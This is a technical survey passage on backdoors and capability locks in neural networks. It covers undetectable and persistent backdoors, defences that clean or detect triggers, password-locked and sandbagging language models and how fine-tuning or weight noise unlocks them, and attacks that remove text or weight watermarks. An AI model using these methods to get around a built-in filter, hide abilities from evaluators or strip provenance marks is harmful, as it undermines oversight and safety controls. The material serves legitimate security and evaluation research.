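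A lock must keep the attacker's advantage small, but it does not need to be undetectable, as the encrypted add-on shows. If honest and locked files differ by 6 percentage points, as in the example above, the argument cannot rule out an attack that succeeds on 6 of every 100 releases.

The larger difficulty is what these backdoors hide.

| Where the backdoor is | What the key gives its owner | Who cannot detect it |
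|---|---|---|
| Signature check beside the model | A chosen label | Anyone limited to queries |
| Random Fourier features | The opposite label | Efficient readers of the weights |
| One layer of random ReLU units | A changed label | Efficient readers, apart from a small advantage |
| Obfuscated network | A chosen output | Efficient readers, if honest models are obfuscated too |
| Random compressing first layer | A collision | Any reader, apart from a small advantage |
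| Noise in a trained classifier | A chosen label | Efficient readers comparing it with a noisy clean model, apart from a small advantage |
| Amplified direction in a trained classifier | A chosen label | Conjectured only |

The bank's model already approves loans, so the backdoor gives it no new ability. Anyone who has the weights can make their own copy approve every loan by changing the last layer, so the trigger is useful only against a copy that someone else runs. With a capability lock, however, the attacker runs the model and wants an ability that S lacks. The file must contain that ability in some form, and the proof must show that the attacker cannot extract it.

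The secrets in these constructions are also small. In a layer with 768 inputs, the sparse PCA assumption allows a secret direction that involves up to 27 of them. There are about $2^{165}$ ways to choose 27 inputs out of 768, so the choice carries about 165 bits of information. That is roughly as much as a long password, which is enough for a key but too little to store a body of knowledge about virology.

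A counting argument rules out extending statistical undetectability to large skills. Suppose a developer wants to hide 400 invented facts of 10 bits each, or 4,000 bits, behind a 128-bit key. If the locked file were statistically close to an honest S, then an honest S would usually contain the same facts under some key, because having a key that works is a property of the file. This would have to be true for every list of facts the developer might have chosen, and there are $2^{4000}$ such lists. But S has only $2^{128}$ possible keys, so it can contain at most $2^{128}$ lists. For nearly every list, an examiner who knew the facts and had unlimited time could distinguish the locked file from S by trying every key. Avoiding this requires a key about as long as the knowledge, and then the key itself supplies the skill. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues avoids the problem because honest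 matrices already have collisions, and the key only identifies one of them.

Computational undetectability has no such limit, since an encrypted skill can be indistinguishable from noise to every efficient algorithm. Of the constructions in the table, only the obfuscated network offers a proven way to use this, by placing H in the hidden branch. The others keep the network in its ordinary form, as a developer would want, but provide no method for storing H in it. Bogdanov and colleagues list forms of control stronger than collisions among their open questions.

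## Why a hidden behaviour can still be removed

A person may be able to remove a backdoor without being able to tell whether the model has one. It is also possible to know exactly where a hidden ability is stored in a file but have no way to use it. People call the behaviour "hidden" in both cases, so readers can overestimate what a theorem about hidden backdoors implies for a capability lock.

### Detecting, triggering, extracting and removing

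Someone who has the weights could try to detect a hidden behaviour, trigger it, extract it or remove it. Detecting it means deciding whether the model has it. Triggering it means finding an input that makes the unaltered model show it. Extracting it means getting the ability in usable form by any method, including editing the weights. Removing it means eliminating it while keeping a model that otherwise works normally.

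Being able to detect, trigger, extract or delete a hidden behaviour H often doesn't help with the other tasks. Someone who holds the weights cannot trigger H behind a signature check, but can extract it by cutting out the check. No efficient examiner can detect the random Fourier feature backdoor, but an attacker can find adversarial examples without the backdoor. Anyone can see and delete the locked part of the encrypted add-on, but only someone with the key can extract H from it.

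| Task | What a capability lock needs | What the backdoor theorems provide |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Nothing, since the developer can announce the lock | Infeasible for several constructions, even with the weights |
| Triggering | Infeasible without the key | Infeasible for the signature check, the obfuscated network and the collision backdoor |
| Extracting | No easier than relearning from S | Infeasible only for the obfuscated network |
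| Removing | Nothing for a locked skill; infeasible for a built-in filter | No general protection |

The two answers in the last row differ because removing a locked skill leaves the attacker with S, which the developer was willing to publish, while removing a built-in filter leaves the attacker with H.

### A network that gradient descent cannot change

An obvious way to remove an unwanted behaviour is to train the model a little more. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors that this can fail completely. Gradient descent, the usual training method, works out how much the loss $\ell$ (the training error) would change if each weight alone moved slightly. It then updates the weights $w$ by

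$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla\ell(w),$$

where $\nabla\ell(w)$ is the list of these sensitivities and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent if every sensitivity is zero. Training then changes nothing, however many steps it runs for.

They prove that anyone can turn any network $N$ into a persistent one that computes the same function. The new network is about three times as large and one layer deeper, and it is persistent for every loss and every set of training data. It consists of three copies of $N$ that receive the same input, followed by a unit that outputs the majority of their answers, each of which is 0 or 1. Changing a single weight can spoil at most one copy, and the other two still form a majority. The majority unit also tolerates small changes. It outputs 1 if the three answers add up to at least 3/2, and since the copies agree, the sum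 is always 0 or 3, so moving the threshold slightly doesn't change the output.

The theorem assumes that whoever trains the network runs plain gradient descent on it exactly as they received it. The proof also uses units that jump between 0 and 1. Such units have zero gradient at almost every setting of the weights anyway, which is why developers train networks with smoother units.

A weight holder doesn't have to accept either condition. They can delete two of the copies and the majority unit, which leaves $N$, and replace the abrupt units with smooth ones. They can also force the three copies to change together, since the zero sensitivities only describe changes to one weight at a time. The copies are easy to notice, because a 16-gigabyte model would become a 48-gigabyte file with three identical parts. A developer could try to disguise them, but the theorem doesn't cover disguised copies.

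Signature backdoors usually persist without any copying. The check outputs "no" on every input that an outsider can find. If it ends in a ReLU or a threshold unit, its weights have no effect on the output for those inputs, so training does not update them. If H were behind such a check, fine-tuning the file on dangerous questions would leave H unchanged and train S instead. The locked branch's survival would not slow down relearning in the rest of the model.

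Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can be made persistent. Bogdanov and colleagues note that Eggen and colleagues' backdoor, which amplifies a direction the network already uses, withstood several post-training defences. This result is experimental, and a different defence might succeed.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, compares removing a hidden behaviour without detecting it to washing one's hands. People can wash off germs without seeing them first, and washing does no harm if there are none.

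One method, from the same paper, is to add random noise to the input many times and average the model's answers. Let $h$ be the suspect model, with outputs between $-1$ and $1$, and let $\tilde h(x)$ be its average output when normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to each coordinate of $x$. Then for any two inputs,

$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|,$$

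so a small change to the input cannot cause a large change in the answer. This holds for every $h$, however maliciously somebody built it. The averaged model also stays accurate if the correct answers vary smoothly. If they change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the inputs are spread evenly over some region with $d$ coordinates, averaging raises the mean error by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$.

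For pictures of 100 by 100 pixels with brightness levels from 0 to 255, if $L=0.0001$ and $\sigma=10$, a trigger that changes one pixel by one level can move the averaged output by at most 0.38, whereas the original output could jump by 2. Averaging raises the mean error by at most 0.2. But if the trigger changes the pixel by five levels, the bound is 1.9, which is hardly a restriction when the original output could jump by 2. Increasing $\sigma$ to tighten the bound reduces accuracy further. The method also needs about a thousand runs of the model to get within 0.1 of the true average with a probability of about 99%.

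A dishonest trainer who knows $\sigma$ can get around the averaging with a trigger that changes the input more. They can also protect the signature with an error-correcting code, so that the check can recover it despite the noise.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses a different method, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s to correct faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To compute $x+y$, a user picks a random number $u$, runs $P$ to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then runs it again to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). Repeating this 101 times with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to about 1%, even though the user never finds out which inputs are faulty.

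This method has an advantage over adding noise because its queries are far from the input in question. A trainer can corrupt the model's answers everywhere near one chosen input without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy, and averaging nearby answers then gives the wrong result. But corrupting the answers to most randomly drawn inputs would make the model fail an ordinary accuracy test.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues count cleaning as successful if, whatever the trainer did, its output is almost the same as a draw from a distribution of clean models. The defender chooses this distribution independently of the suspect model. The suspect model only has to be accurate on average, which the defender can test. The security assumption is that the correct answers follow a suitable pattern, and the paper proves results for three kinds of pattern.

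The first is for what it calls Fourier-heavy functions, whose inputs are lists of $+1$s and $-1$s. Any function of such a list can be written as a sum of products of its entries, each multiplied by a coefficient. In a Fourier-heavy function, every coefficient is either zero or at least $\tau$ in size. If both the suspect model and the true function have a mean squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2$, each of the model's coefficients is within $\tau/3$ of the true one. The model's coefficients are therefore at least $2\tau/3$ in size where the true ones are nonzero, and at most $\tau/3$ where the true ones are zero. This gap lets an efficient search recover the correct list of products from the suspect model. The defender then discards the model's coefficients and estimates new ones from fresh labelled data, so nothing of the backdoor remains.

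This method works for functions that depend on only a few inputs and for shallow decision trees, which reach an answer through a few yes-or-no questions. For a tree of depth $\log_2 n$ on $n$ inputs, cleaning takes polynomial time, whereas the standard method for learning the function from scratch takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ time. However, the theorem applies only if the suspect model is extremely accurate. For $n=1000$, the model can be wrong on at most about one input in 36 million.

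For functions that are close to linear, the defender cleans one answer at a time. They draw two random points on a line through the input $x$, with each point on its own equally likely to be anywhere in the input region. The model is probably right at both points, so the defender extends the straight line through its two answers to get an answer for $x$. They repeat this and take the median. The defender needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables. But the two points tend to be far from $x$ compared with the distance between them, which magnifies small errors. With 1000 input variables, the suspect model has to be within 0.000005 of the right answer on most inputs for the cleaned answer to be within 0.1. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version magnifies errors less and also prevents the trainer from biasing the average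 answer in either direction.

The same idea works for functions close to a polynomial of degree $d$, using $d+1$ points on the line. The errors can then grow by a factor on the order of $(nd^2)^d$, which is about 700 million for 100 inputs and degree 3.

Nobody has shown that the correct answers to a chatbot's prompts follow any of these patterns. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that methods that only query the model need some such assumption. If the correct answers follow no pattern, knowing some of them doesn't help find the rest, so cleaning the model takes about as much data as training a new one.

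### Recognising a trigger on sight

A company that runs a suspect model may not need to remove any backdoor from it if the company can recognise a trigger when somebody sends one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game in which all functions output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function $f$ from an agreed class.
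2. A referee draws a random input $x^*$ from the distribution, which becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to $f$ on $x^*$ and may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives the complete code of one of the functions, together with an input. With equal probability this is $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

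The attacker must choose $f$ before seeing the trigger $x^*$. Otherwise they could pick an $f$ with one odd answer, at $x^*$, and make $f^*$ by moving that odd answer to another random input. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would then see a function with one odd answer and an input unrelated to it, and could only guess which function it was.

A defender with unlimited computing time can win nearly always if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/V$. Here $V$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable probability of winning is

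$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(V\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor".

The defender checks whether the function's other answers support its answer on the suspicious input. They run the function on a random sample of inputs, use the results to predict the answer on the suspicious one, and repeat this with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the function, they flag the input. Each sample has to be small enough that it probably misses the inputs whose answers the attacker changed, but large enough for a good prediction. For $V=1000$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, samples of about 200,000 inputs satisfy both conditions, and the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

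A defender with unlimited time can use a very slow method of prediction. If an efficient algorithm can learn functions in the class from examples, the defender can use it to make the predictions instead. The whole defence is then efficient, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

Defence can also be easier than learning. For decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defender only has to count the questions an input goes through before it reaches an answer. A branch that ends after $k$ questions handles a fraction $2^{-k}$ of inputs, so an attacker who wants to change very few answers needs a very long branch, which ordinary inputs rarely reach. In a tree with 1000 endpoints, the chance that a random input goes through 30 or more questions is at most about one in a million.

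For polynomial-size circuits in general, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists if iO and one-way functions do. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function $C_K$ with key $K$ and publishes it in obfuscated form. Given a trigger $x^*$, they "puncture" the key. The punctured key still computes the function everywhere except at $x^*$, and the correct answer there looks random to anyone who has only that key. The proof then compares three programs:

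- the obfuscated original $f$;
- an obfuscated program that uses the punctured key and has the correct answer for $x^*$ written into it;
- the backdoored program $f^*$, which is the same except that the answer for $x^*$ is wrong.

The original program and the one with the correct answer compute the same function, so under iO an efficient defender can't tell them apart. The program with the correct answer and the one with the changed answer differ only in one bit that already looks random, so an efficient defender can't tell those apart either. Even with the code and the exact trigger, an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing whether the answer was changed. A defender with unlimited time could almost always tell, since the attacker has changed one answer out of $2^n$.

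This proof uses a pseudorandom function because seeing some of its outputs does not help predict the others. A model can contain a circuit that computes such a function, so the theorem shows that no defence can work for every model. It does not show that a language model's triggers are unrecognisable, because the model's answers are related in many ways.

### Locks that are only trained in

These theorems do not cover locks made only by training. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such locks in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to test whether safety evaluators could uncover an ability that a model has but does not show. The experiments were therefore not designed to find the most secure lock.

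The researchers fine-tuned language models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the programming experiment, for instance, a Deepseek model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to restore the full ability by fine-tuning without the password.

On tasks with long written answers, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked performance on others, including abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. A single demonstration contains far too little information to teach a model to program, so the ability must still have been in the weights, and the training only changed when the model used it.

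Training on good demonstrations did not always restore the full ability. On a task that required explaining mistakes in computer code, the trained model still performed much worse than it did with the password. Demonstrations from a weaker model restored only part of the ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check, was used when good answers could be recognised but no good demonstrations were available. It often worked, but less reliably than training on good demonstrations. An attacker might have to rely on it if the locked ability exceeded anything that people could demonstrate.

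Sometimes the attacker does not need to train the model. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports a test of a password-locked Mistral 7B on a shortened set of questions about hazardous knowledge. Adding small random numbers to the weights raised the model's score without the password in all five runs, but brought no detectable improvement when the password was given. This suggests that the trained tendency to answer badly was more fragile than the underlying knowledge.

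Later research supports the general finding, with caveats. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which auditors looked for models that were underperforming on purpose, reports good results from training. It warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back because of goals they developed themselves. This matters less for a capability lock, since a model that a developer has deliberately locked through training is much closer to a password-locked model. The study also tested only ten models, with one team of auditors.

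*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests a method that compares a model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it holds back, and uses the difference to restore the honest answers. The experiments include eleven password-locked models, and the method needs only about 40 pairs of recordings of this activity. For those models, the honest recordings come from running the model with the password. Someone who has the password can already use the ability, so this is weaker evidence about what an outsider could do. The method reached its limit on a password-locked model that was also trained to redirect its internal activity.

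### What is left after removal

Someone who removes a backdoor wants to restore the model's normal behaviour, which almost all of its answers already show. Self-correction uses these answers to correct the few corrupted ones. This method does not open a capability lock, because the attacker needs a skill that the model does not normally show.

An attacker who tries self-correction on a key-locked model can at best get a clean copy of S, because every query they can make without the key returns an answer from S. Deleting the locked branch gives the same result. An attacker gains nothing from this, but whoever runs the model for the public might want to do it to make sure that a leaked key is useless on their copy.

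The methods for removing backdoors can also be used to get around a built-in filter. An adding program might, for instance, return no answer for some pairs of numbers. A user who wants one of the forbidden sums can hide it with a random number, as in the example above, and calculate it from sums the program does provide. This doesn't require inspecting the program's code, so no obfuscation can prevent it. iO's guarantee would still hold, because every program that blocks only the same pairs also reveals the forbidden sums.

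A punctured pseudorandom function, by contrast, has a key that gives the right answer at every input except one. No efficient attacker can work out the missing answer from the others, because the key no longer contains the information needed to compute it.

Whether a filter on a language model can be secure therefore depends partly on how much its permitted answers reveal about the forbidden ones. For example, if the filter only recognises the complete task, a user could ask about each step separately.

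To an attacker, a password-locked model is more like a model with a built-in filter than a lock that needs a key. Its weights contain the strong model and a learned tendency to imitate a weak one when the password is missing. Fine-tuning or noise can remove this tendency and leave the ability in place.

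## Robust watermarks and the argument that they can always be removed

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise their own work. It is robust if nobody can remove it without ruining the work. A built-in filter has to meet almost the same requirement, since the attacker wants to remove the filter and keep a working model. A proof that every watermark can be removed might therefore show that every filter can be removed too.

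Researchers use the word "watermark" for three kinds of mark. A program watermark is part of a program's code and has to survive any rewriting that leaves the program useful. An output watermark is a statistical pattern in a text or picture and has to survive editing by someone who may never have had access to the model's weights. A weight watermark is in the trained parameters and has to survive fine-tuning, added noise and merging with other models. The developer can look for a weight watermark in the weights or, if it affects what the model writes, in the model's text.

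### Marks in programs

Barak and colleagues' paper proving that VBB obfuscation is impossible also contains an early theory of program watermarks. A marking algorithm takes a program, a secret key and a message, and returns a marked program that computes exactly the same function. An extraction algorithm uses the key to read the message. To keep false alarms rare, the chance of detecting a mark in any fixed program with a randomly chosen key must be negligible.

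The weakest security requirement that Barak and colleagues could think of was that every efficient attacker occasionally fails to remove the mark from some program. No scheme can meet even this requirement if efficient iO exists, because the attacker can remove the mark by obfuscating the marked program, without knowing where the mark is. Let $M$ be the marked version of a program $C$, and let $C'$ be $C$ padded with dummy gates to the size of $M$. Since $M$ and $C'$ compute the same function, $\mathrm{iO}(M)$ and $\mathrm{iO}(C')$ are indistinguishable. Making $\mathrm{iO}(C')$ doesn't involve the key, so the extractor almost never finds a mark in it. If the extractor still found the mark in $\mathrm{iO}(M)$, it would distinguish the two obfuscated programs, which iO rules out.

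This argument works only if marking leaves every answer unchanged. Barak and colleagues pointed out that a developer could avoid it by changing the program's answer on one random input and then obfuscating the program to hide the change. In 2016, Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues built watermarks from iO by allowing small changes of this kind. In *Watermarking Public-Key Cryptographic Primitives*, Goyal, Kim and colleagues call the 2016 construction the first to withstand arbitrary removal strategies and say it covered pseudorandom functions and public-key encryption.

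The two results are compatible because iO's guarantee covers only programs that agree on every input. An attacker can therefore use iO to remove any mark that leaves the program's function unchanged. If the mark slightly changes the function, iO helps to protect it, and obfuscating the program again preserves the altered answer, so the developer can still detect the mark.

Nishimaki's *Equipping Public-Key Cryptographic Primitives with Watermarking* describes such a mark as a hole. For example, a marked program might sign every message except one secret message $m^*$. The developer tests a suspect program by running it on $m^*$. If it fails but signs other messages correctly, it carries the mark. To remove the mark, an attacker would have to make the program sign $m^*$, and anyone who could do that could forge a signature.

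However, an attacker can easily add holes. Suppose the developer encodes each bit of a message by disabling one of two inputs. An attacker who knew both inputs could disable the other one too, making the bit unreadable. The scheme therefore uses a pseudorandom function to choose many secret inputs for each bit.

A mark of this kind is a missing ability that nobody can restore, which makes it a small capability lock of the deletion type. It is secure because the published program doesn't contain what someone would need to restore that ability.

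These schemes cover only some programs. According to Nishimaki, Cohen and colleagues observed that nobody can watermark a function that is learnable from queries, because an attacker can query the marked program, learn the function and write a new program for it. They also observed that the original program must be hard to guess, or the attacker could write it without looking at the marked copy. Liu and Zhandry (2024), in *Composability in Watermarking Schemes*, note that provably secure program watermarks seem limited so far to cryptographic operations such as signing and decrypting.

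Making each key open a slightly different version of H could still help to trace a leaked key. A leaker who hides their key inside an obfuscated copy of the key-locked model is untraceable only because every key opens the same H. But leakers can also cooperate, and Goyal and colleagues point out that earlier constructions from standard assumptions fail once an attacker has two copies with different marks. Their own constructions for signatures and encryption withstand such attackers, in some cases only up to a fixed number of copies.

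Goyal and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier definitions. Suppose a marked signing program attaches a tag with the owner's name to each signature, and the verifier ignores the tag. Anyone can delete the tag, but the scheme still counts as secure. Deleting the tag changes almost every output, so the result doesn't count as a copy of the program under the old definition, even though all its signatures are valid. They therefore require the mark to survive in any program that still produces valid signatures. A language model needs a similar definition, since an attacker could reword all its answers without making them less useful.

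### A random walk to an unmarked text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and picks one at random, and a text watermark biases this choice. In the KGW scheme, the preceding tokens determine which part of the vocabulary counts as "green", and green tokens are made slightly more likely. The developer later detects the watermark by counting green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens contains about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 144 green tokens is 6.2 standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion texts.

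In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any output watermark without knowing the key or the watermarking scheme. The attacker starts with a marked response $y_0$ to a prompt $x$ and needs to produce an unmarked response of the same quality, even if its meaning differs. If the prompt asked for a school essay, any unmarked essay that would get the same grade is good enough.

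The first assumption is a quality oracle, which means that the attacker can compute a score $Q(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 for any response $y$. The second is a perturbation oracle, a procedure that makes a small random change to a response. It might delete a few words and let a small language model fill the gap. The changed response must be at least as good as before with some probability $\epsilon_{\text{pert}}$ above zero. The attack is then:

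1. Compute the quality $q_0=Q(x,y_0)$ of the marked response.
2. Make a small random change to the current version.
3. Keep the new version if its quality is at least $q_0$, and otherwise discard it.
4. Continue until $t$ changes have passed the check.

This is a random walk among all responses with quality at least $q_0$. The third assumption is that the walk mixes. The walk must be able to get from any of these responses to any other, and it must not be confined to a fixed cycle. A standard theorem then implies that the probability of being at each response approaches a fixed distribution $\pi$, wherever the walk began. The mixing time is the number of steps needed to get within a small error $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ of $\pi$.

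For a given quality standard, $\pi$ depends on the prompt and on how the attacker makes changes. It doesn't depend on the watermark key, which the attacker never used. The final text is therefore almost like one that somebody wrote before the developer chose a key. The detector must rarely flag such texts, or it would accuse innocent people. If it flags any fixed text with probability at most $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$, then

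$$\Pr[\text{the final text has no mark}]\ \ge\ (1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}})(1-\epsilon_{\text{dist}}).$$

For example, suppose a text has 20 places where either of two synonyms works equally well, which allows about a million versions. Each step of the walk picks a place at random and then picks one of its two words at random. The walk takes 72 steps on average to visit every place, after which all the versions are equally likely. If the developer's key marks 1% of the versions, the final text has a 1% chance of being marked. If half the attempted changes failed the quality check, the attacker would need about 144 attempts on average.

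The formal theorem guarantees only about half the probability above, or 45% for a false-positive rate of 10%, because it assumes mixing only for quality standards at or above a median, and roughly half of all marked responses may start below that level. If we also assume mixing for lower standards, the guarantee is close to $1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$.

Some prompts have only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a prescribed format. Zhang and colleagues point out that such prompts rule out both a quality-preserving walk and a watermark, because the attacker and the developer each need several good answers to choose from. They expect more capable models to help the attacker. An attacker could ask a very capable model for an answer that also meets an arbitrary numerical condition, so strict that only one good answer is likely to satisfy it. The model would then have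 no freedom to add a mark.

### Does the attack work?

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks. Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, wrote 200-token continuations of news articles. A weaker model, T5-XL, made the changes, while a reward model checked the quality and GPT-3.5 looked for remaining errors. GPT-4 then compared each altered text with its original on a scale from −1 (strongly prefers the original) to +1 (strongly prefers the altered text).

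| Watermark | Standard deviations above chance, before | After | GPT-4's average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram, which uses one fixed green list | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| EXP, which preserves the model's usual probabilities | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

All three averages ended below 1.645, the usual threshold for a false-positive rate of 5%. The quality check was essential. When T5-XL wrote 40 continuations by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's marked text every time. The quality scores in the table include only texts from which the attack removed the mark. The attack also brought two image watermarks below the 5% threshold on average, with a slight loss of quality.

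Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, disputed that the assumptions hold in practice. To test mixing, they took two responses to the same prompt, ran the walk from one of them, and asked a language model which response the altered text came from. If the walk had mixed completely, no judge could have done better than chance. Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models correctly answered the rest. The origin was still recognisable after 1,000 steps of word replacement.

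This is good evidence against complete mixing, but the attack doesn't need complete mixing to succeed. A story can keep the characters and plot that reveal its origin after its wording has changed enough to remove the watermark. Zhang and colleagues prove that mixing is sufficient for removal, not that it is necessary. Without mixing, their guarantee doesn't hold, and only experiments can show how often the attack works.

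The attack worked much less often in tests by Harel-Canada and colleagues than the earlier results suggested. They tried seven ways of altering text on three watermarks and removed the mark from 26% of texts on average. When volunteers reviewed texts that had lost the mark, they judged about 60% to be worse than the originals. The success rate fell to about 10% when only texts that kept their quality were counted.

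One reason was poor quality control. The best automatic judge predicted whether people would consider an edited text worse with an F1 score of 77%, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that cheap reasoning models might do better. Their judges date from 2024 or earlier, so this obstacle has probably shrunk.

The averages also understate what a determined attacker can do, because they include methods that hardly ever work, and an attacker would choose the best method for the watermark they face. Replacing single words never removed the Adaptive watermark, but rewriting one sentence at a time removed the SIR watermark from 75% of texts, and from an estimated 49% with no loss of quality. The quality estimates are rough, since ten volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and method.

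Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that a walk can reach every good text. *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* might both be excellent answers to a request for a story, but the texts halfway between them would probably be incoherent. If the quality standard is strict, the good answers may form separate groups that small changes cannot connect. The researchers suggest that an attacker might still move between groups by allowing brief dips in quality or making larger changes. A group might also contain plenty of unmarked texts, so the attacker would not need to leave it.

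Developers can achieve more if they only promise that a watermark will survive limited editing. In 2024 Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes, which are error-correcting codes whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) summarises how these codes work as a watermark. The developer's program draws a new seed for each response and chooses tokens that tend to agree with it. The detector then looks for this correlation, which a limited number of edits won't remove.

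Suppose 60% of the tokens in a 1,000-token text agree with the seed, when 50% would be expected by chance. For a detector that knows the seed, this is 6.3 standard deviations above chance. If an attacker replaces a random fifth of the tokens, agreement falls to 58%, still 5.1 standard deviations above chance. If they replace four-fifths, it falls to 52%, or 1.3 standard deviations, which is too little for reliable detection. This is consistent with the impossibility argument, in which the attacker can make as many changes as they like.

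### Marks in weights

If these text watermarks depend on the program that picks the tokens, anyone who holds the weights can avoid them by using an ordinary program instead. *OpenMarkX* (2025), a platform for testing watermarks on open models, therefore focuses on signals that owners train into the weights before release. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that a model can learn to write watermarked text without a special token-picking program. The mark survived edits to around 20–30% of the text, but further fine-tuning on normal text removed it. The paper suggests using such marks for chat models that users are unlikely to fine-tune, but this would not stop an attacker who fine-tunes the model to remove the mark.

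Christ and colleagues designed a weight watermark with a proof. The last layer of a language model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary and adds a constant, called a bias, to that score. The watermark adds a small random number to each bias, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\varepsilon$. The list of these numbers, $\Delta$, is the key. Raising a token's bias by 0.5 makes that token about 1.65 times as likely relative to the others. To check a text, the developer adds up the entries of $\Delta$ for each distinct token in it. The total is around zero for ordinary text and positive for text from the marked model. If the developer has the weights, they can compare the biases with the originals instead.

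Let $w^*$ be the list of the $n$ original biases and $w$ the marked list, which is about $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ away. To remove the mark, the attacker has to move a substantial part of the way from $w$ back towards $w^*$. If they don't know the direction, a move of length $\ell$ brings them only about $\ell/\sqrt n$ closer, because there are $n$ independent directions. They would have to move so far that the model becomes useless. Christ and colleagues prove that an attacker who ends up within

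$$\frac{\varepsilon n}{\sqrt{\log n}}$$

of the original biases has only a negligible chance of having removed the mark. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this distance is about 57 times as large as the change that added the mark.

The proof assumes that an attacker who sees $w$ considers the original $w^*$ equally likely to lie in any direction from it, at distances that match the normal distribution. An attacker who knew $w^*$ could simply restore it. *OpenMarkX* points out that many open models have no bias in the output layer. The original biases are then all zero, so the attacker knows them exactly and can delete whatever the developer added. If the developer started from a public base model, the attacker could use that model's biases as a good guess at the original ones. The proof for detection from text also assumes that the attacker changes only the biases of the last layer. Christ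 and colleagues argue that other changes wouldn't help much, but leave a formal proof to future research.

In their experiments on OPT models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, the detector recognised at least 80% of responses of around 300 tokens when $\varepsilon$ was 0.5 or more. They also attacked the larger model by adding further noise to the biases. With $\varepsilon=1$ and noise twice as strong as the mark, the detector still recognised at least half of the responses, even though the quality score fell to 0 out of 100, compared with about 60 for an unmarked model. This attacker added noise blindly, so the result is little evidence about attackers who know more.

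The theoretical guarantee is also weak for short texts. The bound on the probability of missing the mark is $e^{-\varepsilon^4T}$, where $T$ is the number of distinct tokens. For $\varepsilon=0.3$ and $T=100$, the bound is 44%. Most responses in the experiments had fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

The statistical backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues can serve as a proof of ownership. Its secret is a vector $z$ that the first layer maps almost to zero. To prove that they trained the model, the owner reveals $z$, and anyone can check with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output for $z$ as for an input of all zeros. An efficient attacker who has the weights can produce such a vector with only negligible probability. To keep $z$ secret, the owner could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that the owner knows $z$ without showing it to them.

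The theorem covers the model as the owner published it, but anyone who holds the weights can change the first layer. Suppose this layer turns 100 inputs into 10 numbers, using weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the holder adds random noise 1% as large as the weights. The length of the layer's output for $z$ then rises from almost zero to about 0.3. Searches without the secret reached a shorter length, 0.03, at this size, so the owner's vector would no longer prove anything. The noise would probably do the model little harm.

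### From unmarked texts to unlocked models

The walk through texts suggests a similar attack on a locked model. The attacker changes the weights slightly at random, runs a benchmark, keeps the new version if its score is at least as high as the original model's, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues prove their theorem for outputs, so applying it to weights extends their reasoning beyond what they proved.

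Benchmarks are easier to score than essays, but they cover only some of a model's abilities, and the random walk can damage the others without anyone noticing. The assumption that the walk mixes is also more doubtful for models than for texts. Texts of a few hundred words didn't mix within 1,000 steps, and a model has billions of weights to change.

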